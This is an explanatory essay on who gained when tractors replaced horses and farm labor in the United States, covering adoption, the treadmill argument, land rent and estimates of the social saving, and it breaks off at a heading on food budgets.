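# Who captured the gains when tractors replaced farm labor and horses

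## What did the tractor replace, and how quickly?

A farm tractor is an engine on wheels that pulls and powers equipment such as plows, planters, cultivators and harvesters. American firms began selling gasoline models in 1902. In 1910 farmers in the United States owned about a thousand tractors and some 24 million horses and mules. By 1960 they owned more than 4.5 million tractors and about 3 million horses and mules. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (White, 2008) estimates that the country would have been almost ten percent poorer in 1955 without the tractor.

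Economic theory alone does not settle who captured a gain of that size. It helps to start with what the tractor replaced, because nearly all of it had belonged to someone. Breeders raised the horses, landowners held the fields that fed them, and hired hands and farmers' sons did the plowing, with or without wages.

### A farm that ran on horses

About 32 million Americans, 35 percent of the population, lived on farms in 1910, according to *Farms and Farm Structure* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2006). They worked between 6.4 and 6.8 million farms, and unpaid family members made up three quarters of the farm workforce. The average farm kept three or four horses or mules.

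The gasoline tractor mainly replaced the animals that pulled farm machinery, which these farms already had in plenty. On the grain farms of the Middle West around 1909, four or more horses drew a plow that cut two furrows at once, another team drew a binder that cut the grain and tied it in sheaves, and a steam engine often drove the threshing machine (Barger and Landsberg 1942, *Changes in Technology*). California farmers harvested an estimated two thirds of their wheat acreage in 1900 with combines, which cut and thresh in one pass. The models of the 1880s commonly needed 20 to 24 horses. People still picked most corn and all cotton by hand.

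Plowing took about 60 percent of the year's total power on a wheat farm, by White's figures, so many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for plowing and had to feed them all year. In *The Horse and the Tractor*, Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein (1921) kept detailed accounts on working farms in Hancock County, Illinois, and found that the average horse worked about 928 hours a year between 1913 and 1917, or some 93 ten-hour days. Feed made up 72 percent of the cost of keeping it. Horses accounted for 30 to 40 percent of a farm's operating expenses. On a wider sample of 316 central Illinois farms, each horse worked about 18.6 acres of crops.

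Farmers fed a good part of those crops to their horses and mules. Olmstead and Rhode calculate in an earlier article, *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), that a mature animal ate the yield of roughly three acres of cropland a year. Nationwide, farm horses and mules consumed the output of about 22 percent of all harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920, and they grazed another 80 million acres of pasture. The United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that by 1944, compared with 1917–21, tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year of feeding and tending animals, in addition to 940 million hours of field work.

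### The count of horses and the count of tractors

The number of horses began to fall in cities before it fell on farms. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) reproduces census counts of 3.2 million horses off farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920, while the number on farms stayed at about 19.8 million. The combined number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and then fell for four decades.

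The number of tractors on American farms grew in two bursts. Farmers owned 25,000 in 1915 and 246,000 in 1920, after wartime grain prices and a labor shortage had pushed many of them to buy, especially on the Great Plains. The number reached about a million around 1930 and stayed near that level through the worst of the Depression, falling slightly between 1932 and 1934. It began to climb again in the later 1930s and passed four million in 1953. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Innovation, incentives, and technology* estimates that each tractor replaced about five animals. That ratio understates the change in one respect, because total pulling power on American farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960 while the area of harvested cropland hardly changed.

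How quickly the tractor took over depends a good deal on the measure. The percentages below come from Olmstead and Rhode, who had to extrapolate the 1920 figure for farms with animals.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | about 93 | 10.8 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 54.0 | 87.7 |
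| 1959–60 | 72.3 | 30.6 | 96.6 |

Tractors supplied more than half of farm power before 1940, but half of farms did not have one until the early 1950s, and the share reached 81 percent only in 1969. The share of farms lagged partly because large farms bought tractors first. In 1940, more than three quarters of farms with sales of $6,000 to $9,999 had a tractor, compared with fewer than a quarter of all farms. The census also counted each Southern sharecropper's plot as a separate farm, which increased the number of farms without a tractor.

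A third measure, Olmstead and Rhode's estimate of the new pulling power farmers added each year by raising colts or buying machines, changed faster than the other two. By the mid-1920s horses supplied only 15 to 30 percent of this new power, except at the bottom of the Depression in 1932 and 1933. This suggests that farmers as a group had chosen tractors within about ten years of the first cheap models, and spent the remaining three decades of the transition wearing out their old stock of horses. The length of the transition matters for how the gains were divided, because throughout it farmers with and without tractors were selling the same wheat and corn in the same markets.

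As tractors replaced horses and mules, the cropland that had grown their feed became available for other uses. These animals, on and off farms, ate the output of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode credit the tractor with freeing the 79 million acres that had fed farm animals, and compare that area to two thirds of the cropland harvested in 1920 in the territory of the Louisiana Purchase. This slightly overstates the tractor's effect, since some animals still needed feed in 1960 and cars and trucks had taken over much of the hauling that farm horses used to do. Still, the freed land was a large addition, equal to around 30 percent of existing cropland, and farmers didn't have to clear forests or drain swamps to get it.

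### Wheat first, then corn, then cotton

The early gasoline tractors weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and suited only big, dry, open fields. Lighter tractors followed, the Bull in 1913 and the Fordson in 1917. Henry Ford built the Fordson on an assembly line, and by the early 1920s it accounted for about three quarters of American tractor sales. It was small and cheap and plowed well, but it sat too low to drive through young corn without crushing it.

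That was a serious defect, because corn and cotton grow in rows, and farmers had to go back through the rows repeatedly to kill weeds (the job called cultivating). In 1921 Handschin and colleagues sorted farm jobs by whether a tractor could do them, in a list that Barger and Landsberg later reprinted. Plowing, disking and harrowing were suitable, while mowing hay and planting, cultivating and husking corn were not. Barger and Landsberg think the list was too cautious, since some farmers were already mowing and harvesting small grains by tractor, but it was right about cultivation.

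Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study estimating that tractors could do 77 percent of field operations for common grains but 38 percent for row crops such as corn. A corn farmer needed four to six horses for the corn work a tractor could not do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm. Buying a tractor therefore meant paying for the machine and still feeding almost the entire team.

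International Harvester, the big implement maker, built the first general-purpose tractor, the Farmall. Its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and only money that the company's president had set aside kept it going. The firm built 214 prototypes in 1924 and put the tractor on general sale the next year. The Farmall had high clearance, wheels that a farmer could slide along the axle to fit the rows, and a spinning shaft to drive the implement behind. Rivals copied it within a few years. General-purpose models rose from under 1 percent of domestic tractor sales in 1925 to 38.5 percent in 1930 and 85.5 percent in 1940.

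Gross tests whether this change in the machine explains where farmers adopted tractors, using data on about a thousand Midwestern counties. From 1925 to 1930, each extra percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat went with an extra 0.4 points of growth in the share of farms with tractors, while the amount of land in corn made no difference. From 1930 to 1940 the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result holds after Gross allows for farm size, mortgage debt, distance from dealers, New Deal payments and the spread of hybrid corn. The 1940 census, which recorded the age of farmers' newest tractors, also supports it. Mechanized farms tended to have models from before 1930 in wheat counties and from after 1935 in corn counties.

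In a rival account from 1991, the historian Sally Clarke argued that Corn Belt farmers wanted tractors in the 1920s but could not borrow to buy them until New Deal programs steadied their finances. Gross answers that the Dakotas led the country in adoption despite terrible foreclosure rates, and that about 80 percent of Midwestern farms owned a car when only 25 percent owned a tractor. Credit surely held back some buyers, but it is hard to see how it could have held back corn growers so much more than wheat growers. Gross estimates that the share of Midwestern farms with a tractor in 1930 would have been 6.6 percentage points higher if corn counties had kept pace with wheat counties.

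Cotton farms were the last to adopt tractors. International Harvester began selling a small tractor in 1934 that could replace a single mule, but workers still had to pick the crop by hand, and landowners who needed them in the fall had reason to keep them all year. In the states from Kentucky down to Alabama and Mississippi, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 3.6 percent in 1940 to 47 percent in 1959.

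Rubber tires appeared on tractors in 1932 and let farmers haul loads on the road. By 1939 most new tractors had them. White dates the standard tractor design to about 1938, and tractors mostly just got larger over the next thirty years.

### Why farmers kept both

Most farmers who bought a tractor kept their horses, at least for a while. In 1940 about four fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules, and only 4.5 percent of all farms had a tractor but no horses or mules. By 1954 that share had risen to 37.6 percent.

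Tractors spread slowly mainly because for years they could do some farm jobs and not others. Another reason was that they made horses cheaper. Horses live a long time, so the existing ones were still available when tractors came in, and their price fell. The real price of a mature horse in 1925 was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed also got cheaper as tractors raised the supply of crops. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this explains why so many studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors, since the studies used horse prices that tractors had already lowered. Low horse prices in the North even slowed adoption elsewhere, and Caterpillar dealers in California shipped horses they had taken in trade to buyers in the South.

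Sentiment also played some part, and many farmers kept the old team until it died. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that left farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to slaughter in federally inspected plants. *The Horse and Mule Outlook*, a Missouri publication of the late 1920s, predicted that tractors would keep displacing horses on larger farms but did not expect horseless farms any time soon.

### The people with a stake, and some terms

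Some farmers adopted tractors early, while most of their competitors still used horses, and others bought them once they were common. Many farmers in both groups were tenants who rented their land for cash or a share of the crop, so a landowner could claim part of any increase in their earnings. Hired workers sold their labor by the day or the season and could lose the work altogether. Tractor makers hoped to profit, but most of the 186 firms in the business in 1921 were gone within a few years. Horse breeders faced a shrinking market. Consumers could benefit simply by buying food.

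Economists call the value a new technique creates beyond the cost of producing and running it the *surplus*. If a farmer's horses and hired man cost $1,000 a year, and a tractor that does the same work costs $700 a year including its purchase price, the surplus is $300 a year.

*Incidence* is how a gain or cost is finally divided among people, regardless of who receives or pays it first. If a farmer gains $300 and the landlord then raises the rent by $200, two thirds of the gain has gone to the landlord, even though the farmer received all of it first.

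*Elasticity* measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price changes by one percent. If the price of wheat falls 10 percent and people buy only 2 percent more, the elasticity is 0.2. Economists call demand inelastic when this figure is below one, and farmers as a group then earn less from a bigger crop. The elasticity of supply is the same measure for producers. If hog prices rise 10 percent and farmers raise 5 percent more hogs, it is 0.5.

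*Land rent* is what land earns in a year after every other input is paid for. If an acre of corn sells for $25, and the seed, the power and the farmer's own time at the going wage cost $19, the land rent is $6. A tenant pays it to the landlord, while a farmer who owns the land keeps it.

Land that once fed horses added to the supply of crops while demand for food was growing slowly. Olmstead and Rhode think this extra land "almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices" between the wars.

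## Why might competition take the gain away from the farmer who buys the machine?

A farmer who cuts costs sharply can end up no richer if the price of the crop falls by as much as the cost. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane based an account of farm incomes on this possibility in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958). He compared farming to a treadmill, on which farmers have to keep adopting new methods just to stay where they are.

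### How the treadmill works

Levins (2001), in *An Essay on Farm Income*, retells Cochrane's argument. The first few farmers to adopt a new technique lower their cost per bushel. They earn more than before because there are too few of them for their extra output to move the market price. As other farmers follow, total output grows and the price begins to fall. The average farmer then has to adopt the technique just to keep the same income. Some farmers don't manage it and leave farming.

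The early adopter earns more than the normal return only until competitors catch up. Economists call this *temporary profit* a quasi-rent.

*Farmers as Price Takers* (Fulton 2005) gives two reasons why the treadmill continues. Each farmer is too small to affect the price, so cutting costs raises that farmer's own return, whatever it does to farmers as a group. Farmers also differ in how willing and able they are to try something new, and those who adopt first may cut their costs by more than the price later falls. *Bumpy Road to Adoption of Precision Agriculture* (Lowenberg-DeBoer 1997) advised farmers that early adopters get most of the profit from a new farm technology, so waiting for it to mature means adopting too late.

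Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of agricultural science, notes that the farmers who remain gain further by taking over the land of those who drop out, and that they are usually the same people who collected the windfall at the start. It adds that farmers' unions seldom complain about this because their representatives tend to come from this group.

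### A hundred farms and one tractor

Suppose 100 farms each grow 1,000 bushels of wheat a year and sell it at $1.00 a bushel. With horses, a bushel also costs $1.00 to grow, counting a normal wage for the farmer's own time and a normal return on the land. A tractor cuts the cost to $0.80, including the cost of the tractor.

The first farmer to buy the machine earns an extra 20 cents on each of 1,000 bushels, or $200 a year. The price barely changes, because one farm in a hundred has little effect on it.

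The outcome depends on whether farmers can grow more wheat. Suppose first that they can, because there is plenty of similar land to plow. Tractor owners will then expand until the price falls to 80 cents a bushel. If the elasticity of demand is 0.25, people buy only 5 percent more wheat when the price falls 20 percent, so a crop of 105,000 bushels instead of 100,000 is enough to remove all the extra profit.

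Consumers then save 20 cents on each of the 100,000 bushels they were already buying, or $20,000 a year. They also gain about $500 from the extra 5,000 bushels, which are worth on average 10 cents more to them than the new price. Their total gain is about $20,500 a year, and tractor owners are back to just covering their costs.

Farmers who kept their horses are worse off than when they started. The table shows how the yearly profit of a 1,000-bushel farm, beyond normal wages and returns, changes as the price falls.

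| Price of a bushel | Profit with a tractor | Profit with horses |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $200 | $0 |
| $0.95 | $150 | −$50 |
| $0.90 | $100 | −$100 |
| $0.80 | $0 | −$200 |

In every row, a farmer is $200 better off with a tractor. The incentive to buy one therefore stays the same, though early buyers hope to make a profit and late buyers are trying to avoid a loss.

Timing therefore decides which farmers gain. If the price falls steadily from $1.00 to $0.80 over ten years, a farmer who buys a tractor at the start gains about $1,000, ignoring interest. A farmer who buys halfway through loses $250 while still using horses, then earns $250 and comes out even. A farmer who never buys loses $1,000 over the ten years and $200 in every year after that. If the same fall in price takes forty years, the first buyer gains about $4,000. American farmers took about four decades to replace their horses,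 so early buyers' temporary profits could have lasted for decades.

### When land limits the crop

Suppose instead that the 100 farms already use all the suitable land, and that an acre yields the same amount of wheat whether a horse or a tractor pulls the plow. The crop stays at 100,000 bushels, and buyers still pay $1.00 a bushel. Once every farm has a tractor, the farms together earn $20,000 a year more than their costs.

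Farmers who rent their land are unlikely to keep that money for long, because other farmers will offer the landlord more for the same fields. In Levins's example, an acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, which leaves $100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. One farmer offers $10 in rent and would keep $90. Another is content with $80 and offers $20. The offers rise until a farmer willing to keep only $20 bids $80 and gets the land. In the wheat example, the same bidding raises the rent by about $200 per farm, which is everything the tractor saved.

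Levins explains that factories can make more tractors, so competition keeps the price of a tractor close to the cost of making it. Nobody can make more farmland in the same way, so its price depends on what it earns. Levins compares an acre to a share of stock in the farm economy and quotes the economist Paul Samuelson: "the price of land is high because the price of corn is high."

The higher rent also raises the sale price of the land. Economists call this *capitalization*, the conversion of expected future income into an asset's price. An investor who wants a 5 percent return will pay $20 for each dollar of yearly rent, so an extra $200 a year adds $4,000 to the price of each farm and $400,000 to the value of all hundred. This increase goes to whoever owns the land when buyers come to expect the higher rent. Anyone who buys a farm later pays for it in full and earns an ordinary 5 percent.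 Farmers who work their own land also receive the gain, but they receive it as landowners and would still receive it if they rented the farm to someone else.

In Cochrane's first version of the treadmill, the gain went to consumers through cheaper food. Cochrane later concluded that if the government held crop prices up to protect farmers, so that prices couldn't fall however much farmers grew, they would bid up the price of land instead.

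### How to divide a fall in cost

Most real cases fall between these two. A short formula closely approximates the split when the cost of every bushel falls by the same amount and the change isn't too large.

Let *k* be the fall in cost per bushel and *x* the fall in price that follows. Buyers respond to the lower price, and the amount they buy rises in proportion to *d* times *x*, where *d* is the elasticity of demand. Growers receive *x* less per bushel but also spend *k* less, so they are better off by *k* − *x* and respond as if the price had risen by that amount. Their output rises in proportion to *e* times (*k* − *x*), where *e* is the elasticity of supply. The market clears when the two increases are equal:

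*d* × *x* = *e* × (*k* − *x*), so *x* = *k* × *e* / (*e* + *d*).

Consumers therefore receive the share *e* / (*e* + *d*) of the saving, and growers and landowners together keep the rest. The table applies this formula to the 20-cent saving with a demand elasticity of 0.25.

| Elasticity of supply | Consumers' share | New price | Left for growers and landowners, per bushel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output can't change) | 0% | $1.00 | 20 cents |
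| 0.25 | 50% | $0.90 | 10 cents |
| 1 | 80% | $0.84 | 4 cents |
| Unlimited | 100% | $0.80 | 0 cents |

The top row shows the case with no spare land, and the bottom row shows the case with plenty. Who gains depends on how easily supply can grow compared with demand. Consumers do better when their demand is less elastic, because people who want only a little more bread will take a larger harvest only at a much lower price.

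Fulton notes that supply tends to be very inelastic in the short run. It becomes more elastic as farmers have time to buy equipment and break new ground, so a tractor can benefit growers and landowners more in its first years and consumers more later on.

The formula also depends on whether the demand is for one region's wheat or for the whole market's. A single region that sells into a world market faces very elastic demand, because buyers can switch to its wheat from everyone else's. If that region alone cuts its costs, the world price falls by less than its costs do, and its growers keep part of the gain. Growers in other regions get the lower price while their costs stay the same.

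### How farmers as a group can lose

If every bushel becomes 20 cents cheaper to grow, the price falls by at most 20 cents, so farmers who own tractors can't end up worse off, and only those without tractors lose. Tractor owners can lose too only if the machine brings more crops to market without lowering the cost of every bushel by as much as the price falls. The farm tractor may well have done this, because it freed land that had grown feed for horses.

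Suppose this land yields another 200 bushels for sale on each of the hundred farms. The total wheat crop rises 20 percent, to 120,000 bushels. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 at every price, people will buy that much only if the price falls 31 percent, to $1.00 / 1.2², or about 69 cents. The farms' total revenue then falls 17 percent, from $100,000 to about $83,300.

Each farm now takes in $833 instead of $1,000. The tractor has cut the cost of the original 1,000 bushels to $800, so a farm would come out ahead if it could grow the other 200 bushels for less than $33. They cost 80 cents each, or $160, which leaves the farm $127 a year short of a normal return. Consumers gain about $33,300 a year, which is more than the total net gain of roughly $20,700, because farmers and landowners together lose about $12,700.

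Farmers would plant less wheat if they had a better use for their land and time. Where they don't, the loss reduces land rent and the family's own earnings until enough people leave farming or demand catches up. A 20 percent increase is a plausible assumption, since farm horses and mules once ate roughly that share of the harvest. But tractors freed that share over decades, and a growing population absorbed some of the extra food.

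The same thing can happen in less extreme cases. Suppose growers bring 20 percent more to market at any given price than before, and the elasticity of supply, *e*, is the same at every price. After covering their costs, growers and landowners then keep a fixed fraction of revenue, 1 / (1 + *e*). The amount they keep falls whenever revenue falls, and revenue falls whenever the elasticity of demand is below one. This kind of expansion lowers costs by the same percentage on every bushel, so growers save only a few cents on each bushel that was already cheap to grow, but they still sell it at the new, lower price.

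In *Are American Farmers Better Off as a Result of Technology Gains?*, Debertin (2001) separates techniques that increase what an acre or a worker can produce, such as larger tractors, from techniques that cut costs, such as a cheaper weedkiller that works as well as the old one. The difference tends to fade with time. Debertin reports an argument by the agricultural economist Neil Harl and colleagues that cheaper production makes it worthwhile to plant poor land that farmers had left alone, so cutting costs also leads to larger harvests and lower prices.

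Economists disagree about whether American farmers as a group lost. Tweeten (1998) describes the treadmill as part of an old view in which farming can never adjust fast enough to new techniques to escape low returns. In a later calculation, which Debertin reproduces, Tweeten compared 1999 with the years 1910 to 1914. The prices farmers received, relative to the prices they paid, had fallen to 36 percent of their earlier level, but output per unit of input had risen 3.94 times as high. Multiplying the two gives 1.42, so Tweeten concluded that farmers had gained. Debertin repeated the exercise for 1949 to 1994 with slightly different data. Productivity rose to 2.58 times its starting level while relative prices fell to about a third, which gives about 0.84 and suggests that farmers had lost.

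Together, the two results suggest that farmers made most of their gains before 1949, by which time tractors already supplied most of the pulling power on farms. This inference is loose because the price series differ and the two world wars raised demand for American crops. The calculations also cover all new techniques, including hybrid seed and weedkiller, so they don't isolate the tractor's effect. They don't measure income per farmer either, which can rise while total farm income stagnates if many farmers leave.

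### Why farmers buy the machine anyway

Fulton uses a game to show how people can knowingly make choices that leave all of them poorer. Two regions grow the same crop, and each decides whether to invest in cutting its costs. If neither invests, each earns 10. If only one does, it earns 15 and the other earns 7. If both invest, each earns 12 in one version and 9 in another. In the second version, both would have been better off if neither had invested, but each region still earns more by investing, whatever the other does.

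A hundred wheat farmers are in the same position and are even less likely to reach an agreement. Levins argues that the treadmill is a problem only because farmers decide one by one, and would like them to judge a new technology together before anyone uses it. Cochrane instead wanted the government to give every farmer a quota on how much they could sell. The plan came out of the 1960 presidential campaign, and the Kennedy administration put it into its first farm bill. Congress never enacted it, and opponents called Cochrane a killer of freedom.

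### What has to be true for this to work

The treadmill depends on many sellers, none of whom can influence the price. If one company owned all hundred farms, it would have no reason to grow more wheat and push its own price down. It would buy the tractors, keep the crop at 100,000 bushels or even cut it, and hold on to the $20,000.

The machine also has to be for sale to everyone, at a price close to what it costs to make. A farmer who had the only tractor would keep earning the extra $200 a year if no one else could ever get one. A manufacturer that controlled all tractors could take the gain itself by charging each farm up to $200 a year more than they cost to make. *Recent Cost Increases* (Boutwell and Little, 1975) summarizes Cochrane as arguing that the cycle continues only while new technology is publicly available and farmers can afford it. Tight credit slows the cycle, so farmers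 who can pay cash keep the gain longer.

Finally, competition lowers the price only if existing farmers can expand and new ones can start. Quotas and a shortage of land stop the price from falling, and the gain then goes to whoever holds the quota or the land.

Even when all of this is true, the treadmill explains only why a better machine doesn't make farmers permanently rich, not why they should be poor, as Cochrane wanted it to. Fulton points out that falling crop prices don't necessarily mean low farm incomes, which also depend on the market for farm labor. If farm families can easily take jobs in town, enough will leave that those who stay earn about what town work pays. Farm incomes that stay low for decades need some further cause, such as the difficulty of moving or a shortage of other jobs.

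### Farmers who stay ahead

The worked example treats all farms as identical, which Fulton regards as the main weakness of the basic account. Fulton rebuilds the account with farmers whose costs differ because of their education, management or land quality. The price then settles at the cost of the last farmer who still finds the crop worth growing. Farmers with lower costs earn a margin, which competition removes only if other farmers can match those costs.

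Tractors could create this kind of lasting margin because a tractor costs about the same on a small farm as on a large one. If it costs $100 a year to own, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each bushel on a farm growing 1,000 bushels and 5 cents on a farm growing 2,000. Debertin notes that farmers who buy larger equipment have a reason to look for more land to spread the cost over. Farmers who are already doing well can afford to expand first. They can also offer more for land, and Fulton argues that their bids generally set its price. Farmers with higher costs must then either pay more for land than it is worth to them or stay small.

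Competition would take the part of the gain that any farmer can get by buying a tractor, but a large or skillful farmer might keep the rest until others could match the farm's size or the farmer's skill. Landlords may get some of this advantage too, but a good farmer has to outbid only the next-best farmer for the land, and can keep the difference between what it is worth to each of them.

Settling this would require accounts for the same farms from before they bought tractors until ten or twenty years after most of their neighbors had them. The accounts would have to charge each farm market rent for its land, even if the farmer owned it, and a normal wage for the farmer's time. If the early buyers' costs per bushel were still lower than their neighbors' at the end, they had a lasting advantage. If the gap was just as large before they bought tractors, the farmer's skill or the quality of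 the land explains it better than the machine.

A count of which farms survived would be much weaker evidence. Fulton observes that many farmers accept low pay for their own work in exchange for owning land they expect to rise in value, so a farm can stay in business for a generation without profiting from its tractor.

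## How large was the gain, and how much of it reached consumers?

The 20-cent saving in the wheat example was an assumption. To find the real saving, an economist has to work out what farming would have cost if the tractor had never existed.

Economists measure the gain from an invention by its *social saving*, the extra resources a country would have needed to produce the same output without it. The economic historian Robert Fogel made the method famous in the 1960s by estimating that railroads had saved the United States only about 1 percent of its national income in 1890. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, applied it to the tractor and estimated a saving of 8.0 percent of national output in 1954, a little below White's earlier estimate of almost 10 percent for 1955.

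### The United States of 1954 with horses

Steckel and White imagine an outsider who buys all of the country's engine-driven field machinery at its current value, then removes it, along with all knowledge of how to build it. Farmers spend the money on horses and mules. They keep the hybrid seed, fertilizer and other improvements that had raised yields since 1910. No other country has tractors either.

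In 1910 farmers owned $12.52 worth of work animals and machinery per acre of crops. In 1954 they owned $12.77 worth at 1910 prices, excluding cars and trucks. Since the two kinds of power cost about the same to buy, the tractor's advantage must have come from saving land and labor.

Part of the gain was land that no longer had to feed work animals. Farmers in 1910 kept nearly seven work animals for every 100 acres of crops. Even at the higher yields of 1954, that many animals would have eaten the corn, hay and oats from about 22 of the 100 acres. Bad weather and other causes would have ruined the crops on another 4 acres, leaving 74 for other uses.

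Farmers harvested 329 million acres in 1954. Growing horse feed as well would have raised the total to about 429 million, but Steckel and White judge that the country had just under 400 million acres fit for crops. To fit within that limit, they assume that farmers would have stopped exporting anything except cotton and stopped adding to the large stocks of unsold crops. They also assume that the country would have been about 9 percent poorer and that food purchases fall 0.2 percent for each 1 percent drop in income (an income elasticity of 0.2), so people would have bought 1.8 percent less food. After fitting the crops to the land available in each state, they estimate that farmers would have needed 382 million acres.

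To estimate how much labor farming with horses would have required in 1954, Steckel and White assume that each state would have needed as many workers per acre as it did in 1909, when the national average was 39 per 1,000 acres. That makes 14.4 million farm workers. Farms actually used the equivalent of 5.98 million full-time workers in 1954, so farming with horses would have required another 8.42 million.

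The table shows the full calculation. Each worker counts as 2,000 hours of labor a year at $1.65 an hour, the average wage that year in the goods-producing industries.

| Item | Billions of 1954 dollars |
|---|---|
| Work of 8.42 million people | 27.8 |
| Exports given up | 1.0 |
| Additions to crop stocks given up | 0.6 |
| Grazing lost on 53 million acres of pasture | 0.2 |
| Less the fuel that tractors burned | −0.4 |
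| Total | 29.2 |

The total equals about $177 for each American and 8.0 percent of national output, which was $364.8 billion. Labor makes up 95 percent of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of workers and the value of their time.

### Reasons to doubt the eight percent

Using a wage of $1.65 assumes that everyone who left farming found a job in manufacturing, mining or construction at average pay. Steckel and White acknowledge that service jobs paid somewhat less. Each ten-cent reduction in the wage lowers the total by $1.7 billion, or nearly half a percentage point of national output. When a sharecropper ended up in casual day labor or out of work, the labor freed was worth much less than $1.65 an hour.

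Another assumption about wages has the opposite effect. Steckel and White suppose that industry could lose eight million workers without each remaining worker becoming more valuable. But factories would have cut their least valuable work first, so each further loss would have cost more than the last.

The figure of 2,000 hours a year looks too high. By Steckel and White's own figures, farm workers averaged about 1,860 hours in 1910. Using 1,860 for the horse farms lowers the labor item to about $24.5 billion and the social saving to 7.1 percent.

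Holding labor per acre at its 1909 level is a bigger problem, because it credits the tractor with every hour farmers had saved since then, however they saved it. Olmstead and Rhode report a USDA estimate that by 1944 cars and trucks were saving farmers 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel a year, compared with 1917–21. Electricity and better roads also saved time. Steckel and White reply that labor had been scarce in America for generations, so horse farming already used about as little of it as it could. That is hard to believe for the whole country. California grain growers were driving teams of more than 20 horses while many Southern families worked a plot with one mule, and 1954 wages would have given farmers everywhere a strong reason to use bigger teams.

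The estimate also covers combines and corn pickers, not only tractors. By 1954 farmers owned 980,000 combines and 688,000 corn pickers. Steckel and White count these machines because they needed an engine to pull or drive them. This is reasonable for a study of engines on farms, although horses had pulled combines too.

Perhaps the weakest assumption is that people would have gone on eating nearly the same food. The extra labor would have cost $27.8 billion, but all the field crops grown in 1954 were worth only $16.8 billion. If crops had become that much more expensive to grow, meat and milk would have become luxuries for many families, and people would have eaten more bread instead. Steckel and White account for people buying less food as incomes fall, but not as prices rise, so they overstate the loss.

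Steckel and White's estimates also leave out some benefits. A farmer with a tractor could wait until the danger of frost had passed and still plant in time, or harvest the whole crop near its best. If machines caused a third of the rise in corn yields, as the economists D. Gale Johnson and Robert Gustafson estimated in 1962, the social saving rises to 8.5 percent. Steckel and White also put no money value on the relief from hard physical work. One or two people had to lift a horse-drawn plow out of the soil at the end of each row, turn the team and set the plow again.

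### A much smaller estimate

Olmstead and Rhode calculate that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year, the work of 1.72 million people. This is about a fifth of the labor saving that *Engines of Growth* estimates, and it accounts for 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

The difference comes mostly from what each pair of economists counts. Olmstead and Rhode add up savings by type of job instead of imagining a whole economy without tractors. They start from USDA's estimate of 1.7 billion hours saved by 1944. For later years, they note that growing the major field crops of 1959 at the 1944 rate of labor per acre would have taken another 3.67 billion hours. They credit the tractor with three quarters of the saving in preharvest work and none of the saving in harvest work, because balers, combines and cotton pickers were spreading at the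 same time. Then they add the hours of chores that disappeared with the horses and subtract the time farmers spent repairing machines.

They mean this estimate as a minimum. The table adds back some of what they left out and values every hour at $1.65 to make it comparable with the other estimate.

| What counts as the saving | Hours a year (billions) | Full-time workers (millions) | Share of 1954 output |
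|---|---|---|---|
| Olmstead and Rhode's minimum | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.6% |
| Plus the rest of the field and harvest saving after 1944 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7% |
| Plus the work of growing horse feed, as of 1944 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.2% |
| Steckel and White's labor saving | 16.8 | 8.4 | 7.6% |

More than half of the gap remains. Some of it comes from the extra 53 million acres that farmers plow in Steckel and White's calculation, which would have occupied about two million people. Much of the rest is probably labor that farmers saved by using trucks, electricity and better methods in the barn.

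The minimum looks low. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2024) cites a USDA estimate that farmers spent around 16 percent of their working hours in 1910–14 feeding and tending horses and mules. Farm work took 22.55 billion hours in 1910, so these chores took about 3.6 billion, slightly more than the minimum. Cars and trucks were only partly responsible for ending these chores.

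Pardey and Alston's figures also allow a rough check on the higher estimate. They measure multifactor productivity, which is farm output per unit of all inputs combined. Their growth rates imply that it rose by about half between 1910 and 1954, so farmers using 1910 methods would have needed about half as many inputs again to produce the output of 1954. For those extra inputs to cost $29.2 billion, farm output would have had to be worth about $56 billion. Field crops were worth $16.8 billion, and livestock products, which farmers made partly out of their own crops, are unlikely to have filled the gap. Part of the mismatch arises because the index values farm labor at what it earned on the farm, which was well below the factory wage. But the index also includes the gains from hybrid seed and fertilizer, which shouldn't be credited to the tractor.

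A social saving of between 3 and 7 percent of national output seems easier to defend than one of 8 percent, and even 3 percent is a large gain from one kind of machine.

### What happened to prices

A social saving is a total for the whole country and doesn't measure how much each group received. Consumers would have gained directly if tractors made food cheaper, and they could have spent the money they saved on other things made by people no longer needed on farms.

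Crops became much cheaper over the century. *The Post 1990 New Normal* (Zulauf, Paulson and colleagues, 2023) divides USDA's index of crop prices by the consumer price index and sets the average for 2018–22 at 100. On this scale, real crop prices were 409 in 1920, collapsed by 1932, and recovered to 345 in 1944. They then fell by an average of 4.7 points a year and dropped below their 1932 level in 1991, which implies a level of roughly 124 in both years.

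Real crop prices didn't follow the spread of the tractor very closely. They fell about 70 percent between 1920 and 1932, when farmers were buying their first million tractors, but that period began as wartime demand ended and finished in the Depression. Prices then almost tripled by 1944 while tractors went on replacing horses. Zulauf and colleagues attribute the recovery to New Deal programs that cut production, and then to demand during the Second World War. Prices also kept falling for three decades after 1960, when farmers had few horses left to replace. Ates (2024), in *Inflation-adjusted price indices for corn, wheat, and soybeans show long-term declines*, attributes the long fall to rising productivity in crop production generally.

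### What happened to food budgets

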